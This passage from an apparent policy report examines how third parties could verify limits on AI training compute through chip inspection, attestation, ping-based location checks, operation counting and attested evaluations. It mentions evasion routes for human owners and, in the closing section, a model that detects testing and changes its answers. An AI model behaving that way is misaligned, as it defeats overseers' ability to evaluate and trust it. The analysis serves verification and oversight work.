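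Someone could also divert accelerators before they are fitted with modules. A laboratory that examined only modules would not detect this, because the modules it received could all be genuine. The remedy is to keep records showing that every accelerator leaving the production line either receives a module or goes to a trusted facility for destruction. If a factory wrote off 2% of a million accelerators as faulty and nobody checked, up to 20,000 working accelerators could be diverted as scrap.

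### How many devices to inspect

The most reliable inspections destroy the device, so inspectors have to rely on a random sample. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet has been altered, the chance that *n* randomly chosen devices are all genuine is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, the inspectors need:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 ÷ *f*

If 1% of the devices are altered, that takes 299 inspections. At 0.1%, it takes 2,995. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 299 inspections work about as well for a million devices as for 100,000. The table shows what they achieve in a fleet of 100,000.

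| Altered devices | Chance that 299 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

An owner who wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands of uncontrolled chips, and a few dozen destructive inspections would make that very risky. But one compromised device may be enough to take a powerful model out of the controlled system, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). To reliably find that device by sampling, inspectors would have to destroy almost the whole fleet.

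The standard should therefore set the sampling plan and the design requirements together. If the plan reliably catches 1,000 altered devices but not 100, the cluster must stay within its limit even if 100 of its devices are altered. The encrypted clusters in the flexHEG design don't meet that requirement yet, since a few compromised devices could carry model updates between clusters meant to be separate.

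Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000, which would detect a batch of 1,000 altered devices 63% of the time. They would also give each customer a random selection of devices. A customer who bought 10,000 from a production run of a million would then receive, on average, ten of the 1,000 altered ones. An accomplice in the factory would have to alter about 100 devices for every altered one the customer wanted, which would make the alteration much easier to find.

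Random selection works only if a cheater can't influence it. Inspectors should draw the sample after production has finished, using a random number that both sides helped generate. If a selected device goes missing, it should count as altered, because otherwise owners could hide altered devices by claiming to have lost them.

### Would an inspection find the change?

The figure of 299 assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. The best-known public test of that assumption is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which compared four chips with their design files. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean newer and finer processes.

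*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test in which one researcher changed the chips' design files because the team couldn't modify finished chips. The files contained 40 changes among 3.4 million logic cells. The rest of the team, who didn't know what or where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared each cell with the file.

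They found 37 of the 40 changes, with all 30 detected on the three older generations and seven of ten on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells, most of them on that same chip, and people would have to check each one. Dust and debris caused some of these false alarms.

If inspectors recognise an altered chip only 70% of the time, they need 427 inspections to catch a 1% alteration rate, instead of the 299 they would need if they always recognised one. If they can't recognise the alteration at all, no sample is large enough.

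In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. This method detected all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But all four of the manufacturers' standard cell libraries contained cells that look the same or nearly the same from the back and do different, often opposite, jobs. In a design that the researchers never manufactured, swapping a few of these cells defeated the access controls of a small processor.

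Designers can avoid the problem by barring the nine troublesome cell types, which increased the area of the 28-nanometre design by only 0.013%. A standard could include a pass-or-fail requirement that the design contain no cell that has a lookalike with a different function. A laboratory would need to examine each cell library only once. The rule wouldn't stop every attack, because a foundry could change the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the visible pattern. More elaborate microscopy can reveal some of those changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

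The evidence is much weaker for the chips that matter most here. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that published work on manufactured chips mostly covers generations from 180 nanometres to 28 nanometres, which dates from about 2010. Only four papers dealt with FinFETs, the type of transistor in the H100, and none with the type now replacing them. They conclude that current generations "cannot be properly verified". Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but rival states are unlikely to accept a result from a method they can't examine.

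One way around this is to put the licence check and the halting logic on a separate chip from an older generation, such as 40 nanometres, which inspectors could examine with publicly documented methods. These functions don't need much speed, though recomputing samples of the accelerator's work would still need a faster processor. A separate chip is also easier to remove or leave out than one built into the accelerator, so this design gives up some protection against diversion to get a chip that outsiders can inspect. That seems worthwhile for a limit between rival states, as long as the enclosure stays secure.

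### What inspection costs

Puschner and colleagues needed 23 to 53 hours of microscope time per chip to photograph one layer across about one to two square millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would need 287 to 660 days to photograph 299 chips. Ten microscopes could finish in one to two months, but Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars.

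Scanning a single layer of an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, would take about three and a half years at the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning with many electron beams at once. This is faster but destroys more chips and needs more expensive equipment.

Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on the safety module. This favours a small guarantee processor over thousands of off-switches spread across the accelerator. Baker and colleagues note that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything important. So the scan also has to follow the wires from the module to the circuits it is supposed to control.

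At $30,000 each, 299 accelerators cost about $9 million and 2,995 cost about $90 million. Inspectors could save most of this by sampling modules before they are fitted, but would then miss parts swapped during assembly. For a manufacturer of a million accelerators, destroying one in 1,000 would add an affordable $30 or so to the price of each one sold, excluding laboratory work. For a manufacturer that sold only 10,000, the same 1,000 inspections would cost $3,000 per accelerator.

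X-rays can image the inside of a chip without destroying it, but not yet in enough detail at a useful speed. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the researchers first cut out a fragment less than 5 micrometres across. An earlier method from the same institute reached 18.9 nanometres on a 16-nanometre chip without isolating a sample. Both used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a building. For ordinary laboratories, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that the industry has no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres.

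Coarser X-rays are still useful. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes scans of an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator, at a resolution of around one micrometre, which is much too coarse to show transistors but could reveal an extra or missing chip inside the package. Electrical tests are quicker still, but *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) cautions that quick methods offer little protection against changes that leave normal behaviour intact. A sensible plan would use X-rays and electrical tests on many devices and the microscope on only a few.

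### Relying less on the factory

Inspecting finished devices can be one of several defences. Aarne and Petrie also propose cameras and observers from each bloc in the factory, manufacturing equipment locked to the certified design, and tests by an organisation other than the manufacturer. They expect even an imperfect version of this scheme to make corrupting production harder than other attacks. That is plausible, because an attacker would have to get past several separate groups of people, but nobody has tried the scheme on a production line for AI chips.

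The factory can't easily target the licence check if it doesn't know which part of the chip will perform it. A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) can keep this from the factory, because the user sets up its circuits after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect, and that different devices could use different configurations with the same function.

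This approach assumes that the device loads the certified configuration. Many FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off and reload it from a separate memory chip. According to Karadağ and colleagues, researchers have often broken or bypassed the protections on configuration files. An owner with physical access might therefore be able to replace the configuration. Using an FPGA thus lowers the risk from the factory but makes the enclosure more important.

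If a device has three guarantee processors from different makers and follows the majority, one compromised processor can't approve a false licence. Aarne and Petrie consider a version with two processors, one from each of two rival blocs, in which the device locks whenever their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then approve a false licence alone, but either could stop the other's accelerators by making its own processor give a different output. With a majority vote among three, a single compromised processor can't lock the device either.

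Voting works only if the makers don't collude or share a flawed component. It also moves the problem to the circuit that compares the outputs, which both sides have to trust. That circuit can be very simple, so it would be a good candidate for complete scanning. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure around it, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the price of the device, which would be too much for an ordinary commercial buyer but perhaps acceptable under a treaty.

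For firmware, the corresponding remedy is a *reproducible build*, in which compiling the same source code produces identical files each time. Ordinary builds often differ in small ways, for instance because the compiler records the time, so outsiders can't tell whether the firmware on a device came from the published code. With a reproducible build, several parties can compile the code separately and check that their files match. A standard could require this, and a laboratory could test it in a day.

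Identical files could still contain a backdoor if everyone used the same compromised compiler, a problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. The parties can check for this by rebuilding the compiler from its source code with an unrelated compiler. They also need evidence that the device is running the file they compared, which attestation is meant to provide. Baker and colleagues say that to check the permanent start-up code, inspectors may have to scan the memory that stores it.

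An unclonable identity helps show that nobody has swapped a chip since its last inspection. The secret key comes from irregularities in the chip rather than in the enclosure wall, and an inspector records the matching public key. When the chip arrives at the data centre, it signs a fresh random number, and the inspector checks the signature. This works only if the chip was genuine when the inspector recorded the key. The signature identifies only the chip, so a thief could move a genuine guarantee processor to another board unless the enclosure keeps it attached to its accelerator.

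### Equipment for verifying warheads

Arms control inspectors have worked on a similar problem. When a state agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead, a foreign inspector might want to confirm that the object in the container is a warhead. Radiation measurements could help confirm this, but the raw data would also reveal design secrets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits nuclear-weapon states from helping other states acquire such weapons.

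The usual answer is an *information barrier*. As NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, describes it, the equipment takes data from a measuring device, compares the data with criteria agreed in advance, and shows only a pass or a fail. The host has to be sure that the equipment doesn't record or transmit the secret data, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't simply pass every object, so each side has a reason to distrust equipment supplied by the other. With a safety module, the owner is in the host's position and the verifier is in the inspector's, because the module handles the owner's models and reports an operation count.

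Joint design is the first part of the solution. The United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007, so each could examine the whole design. Aarne and Petrie recommend the same for safety modules, with a written justification for every design choice. Publishing a finished design may not be enough, because a weakness in it can be hard to see. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

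The second part is random selection. The host or a joint team builds several identical units, and the inspector chooses one for use and another to take away and dismantle. If the host has altered one unit of a pair, the inspector has an even chance of dismantling it. A host who tried this at ten sites would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection at all ten. If the host has altered both units, a competent inspector will always find the alteration. The host can also take units at random and check them for hidden recorders or transmitters.

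Dismantling half of the equipment is reasonable when a treaty needs a few dozen instruments, but impractical for 100,000 accelerators. If inspectors sampled only one in 1,000, a cheater who altered just a few devices would be much more likely to escape detection. Dismantling half could still work for the few devices that need the most trust, such as those that issue licences or admit other devices to a cluster.

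The UK-Norway exercises tested the procedures around the equipment. In December 2008, according to the UK government, the two teams negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to do and visited the facilities. The inspection followed in June 2009 and covered the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead. Norway played the nuclear-weapon state and the United Kingdom the state without such weapons, so each side experienced the other's concerns. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* lists understanding those concerns among the main aims of the collaboration. Another exercise, on access to sensitive sites, followed in 2010.

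Module designers could copy this approach. A data-centre owner and a verifier could rehearse an inspection with a dummy cluster, settle what inspectors may touch and photograph, and swap roles before real secrets are at stake. But the exercises involved two allies and no real warhead, so they are weak evidence of how the approach would work between rivals. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into regular use. Progress has been slow even between allies. In a U.S. Department of Energy report (2017), after 15 years of joint work, the United States and the United Kingdom still described their results as a basis for developing advanced equipment.

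Warhead inspectors dismantle an unused measuring device because the host won't release one that has measured a real warhead and may have stored secret data. Owners of AI models could also object to handing over a module that had processed their data for a year. But if inspectors examined only new modules, they would miss anything that an owner changed later. The standard therefore needs a procedure for erasing a used module in front of both sides before it leaves the site. The inspectors should first record a digital fingerprint of the module's firmware, since the erasure could otherwise destroy evidence of a change.

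## What could a third party verify without access to the model?

Even if every delivered module is genuine, a verifier still has to find out how the owner uses the chips. Few AI companies would hand over a valuable model to prove that they had kept to a limit. Regulators currently rely mostly on what developers report. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported training computation.

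Baker and colleagues split the task into declared and undeclared computation. For declared work, the verifier checks that the owner ran what the declaration describes and that the resulting model has the required properties. For undeclared work, the verifier has to rule out spare capacity in known data centres and chips in hidden ones. The table lists eight properties an outsider might want to check.

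| Property | Evidence needed | Who must be trusted | What is revealed | How ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | A random number that the chip signs with its private key | The chip maker, which certifies the keys | Which chip it is | In commercial use |
| Firmware version | Signed measurements of the firmware and the correct values to compare them with | The chip maker and whoever supplies the correct values | Firmware version and settings | In commercial use on recent chips |
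| Location | Reply times to servers at known places | The servers' operator, and the chip's protection of its key | A region tens of kilometres across | Ready for trials |
| Cluster membership | A signed list of the devices that exchanged keys | The guarantee processors and their enclosures | How many chips worked together, and which | Design only |
| Operation count | Signed counts from every device that contributed | The meters, guarantee processors and enclosures | A total, or only that it is below a limit | Needs research and development |
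| Type of workload | Power, network and memory readings | Whoever installs and reads the sensors | When the site is busy, and roughly with what | Usable where the operator cooperates |
| Evaluation results | A signed record of the model, test and score, or a mathematical proof | The chip maker for a record; the proof method for a proof | The score and a fingerprint of the model | Prototypes |
| Absence of undeclared chips | Factory, sales and trade records, imagery and insiders' reports | Factories, customs offices and intelligence agencies | Who owns chips, and where | Partial at best |

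The facts that matter most for a limit on computation, the operation count and the absence of undeclared chips, are among the hardest to establish. Ansari similarly found that, of 20 hardware mechanisms, the ones a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

### Identity and firmware

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre GPUs, remotely checks GPU identity and firmware. A small program on the host computer requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a key that Nvidia has certified. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware, then reports a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

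The check reveals very little about the owner's work, but Nvidia supplies the keys and the reference values and decides whether the hardware passes. A rival state would want to run the comparison against those values on its own computers, and could use reproducible builds to confirm that the values match published source code. It would still have to trust Nvidia's keys unless several parties had supervised their creation.

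A daily check also leaves gaps. An owner who found a way to load altered firmware could restart the chip with it after one check, run it for 23 hours, and restart with the approved version before the next check. A standard could close this gap by requiring the signed report to include a restart count that the owner cannot reset. The verifier would then see the two extra restarts and ask for an explanation.

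Attackers with physical access have undermined attestation on commercial processors. A verifier who does not trust the owner therefore needs the secure enclosure as well as the signed attestation.

### Location from signal delay

A verifier can estimate a chip's distance by timing its reply. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond allows at most half a millisecond each way:

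200 km per millisecond × 1 millisecond ÷ 2 = 100 km

The chip must therefore be within 100 km of the landmark. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner, so a fast reply is evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Congestion varies between attempts, so the verifier can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time.

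Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark, which rules out mainland China but not Malaysia, parts of which are much closer. Landmarks in several cities narrow the area further because the chip has to be within the maximum distance implied by each reply.

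The chip's signing time makes the estimate less precise. If signing takes 4 milliseconds and the verifier ignores this, the circle's radius grows by 400 km. The verifier could subtract the 4 milliseconds, but then an owner who extracted the key and signed in 1 millisecond on a faster processor could use the 3 milliseconds saved to hide 300 km of distance. A standard should set a very short maximum signing time.

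The figure of 200 km per millisecond also assumes ordinary glass fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. If a state might build a dedicated radio link, a cautious verifier should allow 150 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time. This matters little when the forbidden country is thousands of kilometres away, but it matters a lot near a border.

The method also depends on the key staying in the chip. Anyone who extracts it could use it to answer the landmark from a small computer in Singapore while the chip runs in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by physical traits instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Before a regulator could rely on fingerprinting, it would have to work on hundreds of thousands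 of nearly identical chips as they age and change temperature.

Satellite navigation is more precise than delay measurements, but a chip in a data centre may receive no usable signal. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the AI policy think tank IAPS judged GPS much easier to fake than delay. IAPS thought a software-only scheme could be running soon and estimated that it would cost under $1 million to set up and operate for several years.

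### Comparing ways to find a chip

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen made a more cautious assessment in September 2026, in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, they reviewed five categories:

- physical inspections by visiting officials
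- inspections of chips that owners send in by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and the timed replies described above, known as ping-based verification

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. A standard could reasonably start from these criteria, but it would need to specify a distance for "accurate" and an attacker's budget for "secure".

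The CSET team compared the two qualifying methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is unsurprising, since a server can query another thousand chips for very little money, while an inspector has to travel to them. The scenarios all share the model's structure, so their number is weaker evidence than it sounds. A simulation also can't show how quickly smugglers would learn to defeat the pings. CSET would keep inspections to follow up suspicious results, which seems right, because a late reply does not prove that anyone moved the chip.

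CSET expects verifying location from round-trip delay to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and stresses that the method has significant shortcomings. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained round-trip delay. This can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not two data centres in the same city, so the method can't replace a seal or an enclosure that keeps a module with its accelerator.

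CSET also wants one body to hold the record of where each chip should be, even after several resales. It recommends that an independent operator, certified by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, run the landmarks and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Two rival states would need more than a US-certified operator, because whoever controls a landmark can report false times. Each state could run its own landmarks, and the two could compare results.

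A chip's location does not show what the chip is used for, so critics question whether it is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location still helps detect smuggling, where the chip itself has crossed a border, and inspectors can use it to find the right building. For a limit on computation, it is mostly useful as part of a register of chips.

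### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described the tool as a way to verify products' identity and location for export compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

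Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the records will be used in audits by the Commerce Department. Stanciuc also cites Bloomberg, which described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia originally presented the software as an optional service for saving energy and spotting faults.

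The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is a large trial but less than a quarter of the 450,000 advanced chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia didn't disclose the size of its installed base, so outsiders can't calculate what share the tool covers. Voltgrid News notes that the company also gave no start date or list of affected chips, and didn't explain what would happen to a customer that refused.

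Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For a Hopper chip, the verifier gets the host program's readings without a signed check of the GPU's integrity. The program is open source and can only read data, which should reassure the owner, but it runs on the owner's computer, where a dishonest owner could replace it.

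Nvidia has published little about how the tool determines location. According to its technical description, customers can group machines by the site under which they enrolled them, but the customer declares that site. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system also uses server data and communication delays. If so, its reliability depends on where the landmark servers are and how quickly the chips reply, both of which an outside laboratory could measure. Nvidia has declined to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

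The requirement will probably work best on companies that intend to comply. A smuggler would not install the program, or would leave it running until the day the chips moved. A missing report is still useful if someone keeps a list of the chips that should report. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs stopped reporting each month because of repairs and network faults, inspectors would have 1,000 cases to explain, so the rule needs a deadline for owners to account for each missing chip.

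The location check also doesn't show who is using the chips. In November, the Commerce Department issued separate rules against accessing restricted chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Those licences depend on customer checks, because a chip in Malaysia replies to a landmark just as quickly no matter who has rented it.

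### Which chips worked together

Checking cluster membership is easier in some ways than checking location, because the verifier doesn't need to know where the chips are. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes neighbouring systems that confirm they are together without revealing where. The timing argument applies here too, since a one-microsecond round trip over fibre means two devices are within 100 metres of each other. However, only dedicated circuits could reply that fast.

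In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors exchange encryption keys before their accelerators can communicate, so the processors can sign a list of the devices that took part. The list shows the size of the cluster but nothing about the model. It is complete only if the accelerators have no other way to send data. The verifier learns whether this is true from the laboratory's certificate and from inspecting the enclosure.

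For chips without such a module, Baker and colleagues suggest a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing between accelerators. Both sides would vet the tap, and a computer they both trusted would compare the traffic with the owner's declaration. The tap could be fitted to existing chips, but nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

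To check the size of a training run without seeing the model, a verifier needs one total for thousands of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne propose a shared count that would provide it. The owner first declares which accelerators will work together, and each starts with an empty memory and a count of zero. During the run, the owner's software declares every operation so that the guarantee processor can count them all and recompute a random sample. Each interlock passes on a list of the contributing accelerators and their counts, keeping the higher count when an accelerator appears in two lists. At the end, the owner identifies the finished model, and the verifier receives the sum of the list attached to it.

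The lists avoid double counting even when the work branches and rejoins. Suppose accelerator A performs 5 units of work on a model, each unit being 10²⁰ operations, and sends copies to B and C. B and C each do 3 more units and send their versions to D, which averages them and does 1 more unit. D receives "A 5, B 3" from one side and "A 5, C 3" from the other. The merged list is A 5, B 3, C 3 and D 1, which adds up to the true total of 12.

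The total can still be too high. If B had done 40 units on another project and nobody had restarted it, its entry would be 43 and the total would be 52. An honest owner therefore has a reason to restart each accelerator between projects. A regulator enforcing a maximum can accept an overcount because it never hides work.

The owner also has to declare any data that enters the cluster from outside. All these declarations can stay inside the secure enclosure. The guarantee processor could sign a single statement that a model with a certain fingerprint took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the model's structure, its training data or the exact number of operations to the verifier.

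Checking the declarations takes little computing power if the sample is small. A guarantee processor with 0.5% of the accelerator's computing power can recompute at most one operation in 200. If the owner divides a day's work into a million blocks, the processor can recheck 5,000 of them. An owner who falsified one block in 1,000 would have a 99.3% chance of being caught that day. An owner might also leave some work undeclared, but that work is useful only if its results leave the accelerator, and data that differs from what the declared operations produce should fail the check.

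Baker and colleagues describe a fallback for data centres without meters. The verifier estimates the site's total computation from its power use and compares it with the work the owner has declared. Its main weakness is the margin of error. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the estimate is accurate to within 5%. The owner could hide the work of 5,000 accelerators inside that margin, enough to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 58 days.

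### Recognising a workload from outside

Power and network readings may also indicate what kind of work a data centre is doing. Large training runs draw high power steadily for weeks, while the load of a public service varies with demand. Classifiers can recognise training from these readings with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate. Ansari notes that a high share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total is also a useful sign of AI work.

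Ansari rates the method as deployable now only in cooperative settings, because it has not been systematically tested on disguised jobs. An operator could try to mislead the classifier in many ways, such as adding pauses to break up the steady power draw or running unrelated calculations alongside the training to change the mix of instructions. Both waste computing time, so a verifier would want to know how much an operator has to waste before the classifier fails. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads one run across several cloud companies, because each company sees only part of it.

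Even with honest operators, most alarms would be false if forbidden jobs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training runs, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both training runs and other jobs. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Watching each job for several weeks would help somewhat, but a job misclassified one day will probably be misclassified the next.

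Power readings alone are even weaker evidence, because climate models and molecular simulations can also keep thousands of processors busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Until someone measures this, a standard could reasonably use workload classification to decide where to send inspectors, but not to halt an accelerator.

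### Evaluation results without the model

Verifiers may care less about how much computation went into a model than about how it performs on a test, such as one measuring how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. The developer wants to keep the model secret, and the tester wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train the model to give the right answers. There are three main ways to satisfy both.

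#### Attested evaluations

In an *attested evaluation*, the developer and the tester first inspect the program that will run the test. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the tester loads the questions, into a protected environment that neither can see into. The program runs the test, and the hardware signs a record containing the score, along with fingerprints of the program, the model and the questions. Both sides receive the record, and the environment erases everything else.

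Running a model in a protected environment slows it only slightly. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that Nvidia's protected mode slowed an H100 running language models by less than 7% for typical requests and almost not at all for large models. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, inside a protected environment. Trusting the hardware is the harder problem. Baker and colleagues still list as unsolved how to confirm which code ran, and where the model and data were, when the owner may be trying to hide this.

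The fingerprint also has to match the model the developer deploys. Otherwise, a developer could submit a harmless version for testing and deploy another. Any change to the model produces a different fingerprint, so even a trivial update would need a new test or a rule that exempts it. Exempting small updates would be risky, since a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals.

#### Recomputing random samples

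Alternatively, the developer could save regular snapshots of its work, so that a few randomly chosen stretches can be rerun on other hardware and the results compared. The reruns would happen on a small *trusted cluster* that both sides have examined and guard together, so the model never reaches the verifier's own computers.

Repeating 0.1% of a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10²² operations. A trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each averaging 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish that in about seven hours. For models already in use, verification can require little storage. TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (word fragments) that a model produces, so a record of a billion tokens would take about 8 gigabytes.

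The verifier can't require the recomputed results to match exactly. Accelerators round their calculations, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits, so two runs of the same computation can differ slightly. The verifier has to allow a tolerance, and a developer might hide small changes within it. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data designed to pass the recomputation while doing something else. A laboratory could test the comparison as it tests the meter, by planting known deviations and recording the smallest one detected.

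#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the model without disclosing it. For each answer, the developer produces a proof that the committed model gave that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software, without trusting a chip maker or inspecting an enclosure.

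The proofs are very slow to make. zkLLM, presented by Sun and colleagues in 2024, took up to 15 minutes on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model for a text of about 2,000 tokens. The same pass without a proof takes well under a second. Another system, zkGPT, reportedly produced a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds in 2025, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is about a hundred times smaller.

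At 15 minutes per answer, the proofs for a 10,000-answer test would take 2,500 GPU-hours, or about a day on 100 GPUs, which is affordable for a model of that size. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 100 times larger would need 250,000 GPU-hours for the same test, or roughly $750,000 at $3 an hour. A government might pay that once for an important model, but probably not for every update.

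Current proof methods are far too slow to verify training. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to more than 7 billion texts of 2,000 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one forward pass through each text would occupy 100,000 GPUs for about two years, while the training itself would take them around eight hours. Even this estimate is too low, because training also requires a backward pass. Faster proof methods will reduce the proving time, and specialised circuits might reduce it a great deal, but it would have to fall by a factor of thousands.

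Petrie and Aarne offer the guarantee processor as a practical substitute and liken it to a "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof". The verifier learns only that the rule was met, and the processor adds little computation, but the result is only as reliable as the enclosure. For a first standard, attested evaluations on hardware in a guarded room seem the best choice. Zero-knowledge proofs could settle disputes over a few particular answers.

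### Chips that nobody declared

Signed evidence from known chips cannot rule out the existence of undeclared ones. A cluster of 1,000 undeclared accelerators, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days. It would draw roughly a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so this cluster would be near or below the smallest scale their methods aim to detect.

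A third party could start with production records, since only a few factories make advanced chips. Once chips have left the factory, trade data can show that some are missing. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though customs offices also classify goods differently. Neither figure shows where the servers are now.

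Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are very uncertain because they depend on how much smuggling remains hidden. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the hidden share might be 50% or 90%. If it is 50%, the true number is twice the known number, and if 90%, ten times. A treaty that based its limit on the lower figure could leave one side with a large secret reserve.

Ansari notes that infrared satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, and electricity records can reveal large clusters of GPUs. Both methods work much better for 100,000 accelerators, which draw as much power as a small city, than for 1,000.

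People may be the best source of evidence about smaller sites. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, and consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use because they need no new technology. If each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and just under 10% with ten. The true chance may be far lower, because a state could choose loyal staff and threaten their families. If AI systems take over more of engineers' work, secret projects will need fewer people and this source of evidence will become weaker.

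### Alignment and dangerous capabilities

No measurement in the table can establish whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims its developers and users intend. A guarantee processor can count the operations that produced a model, and an attested evaluation can record the model's answers to 10,000 questions. But a model that behaved well on those questions could still behave badly in an untested situation, or could detect that it was being tested and change its answers. Access to the model would help researchers look for such behaviour, but they have no accepted method for ruling it out.

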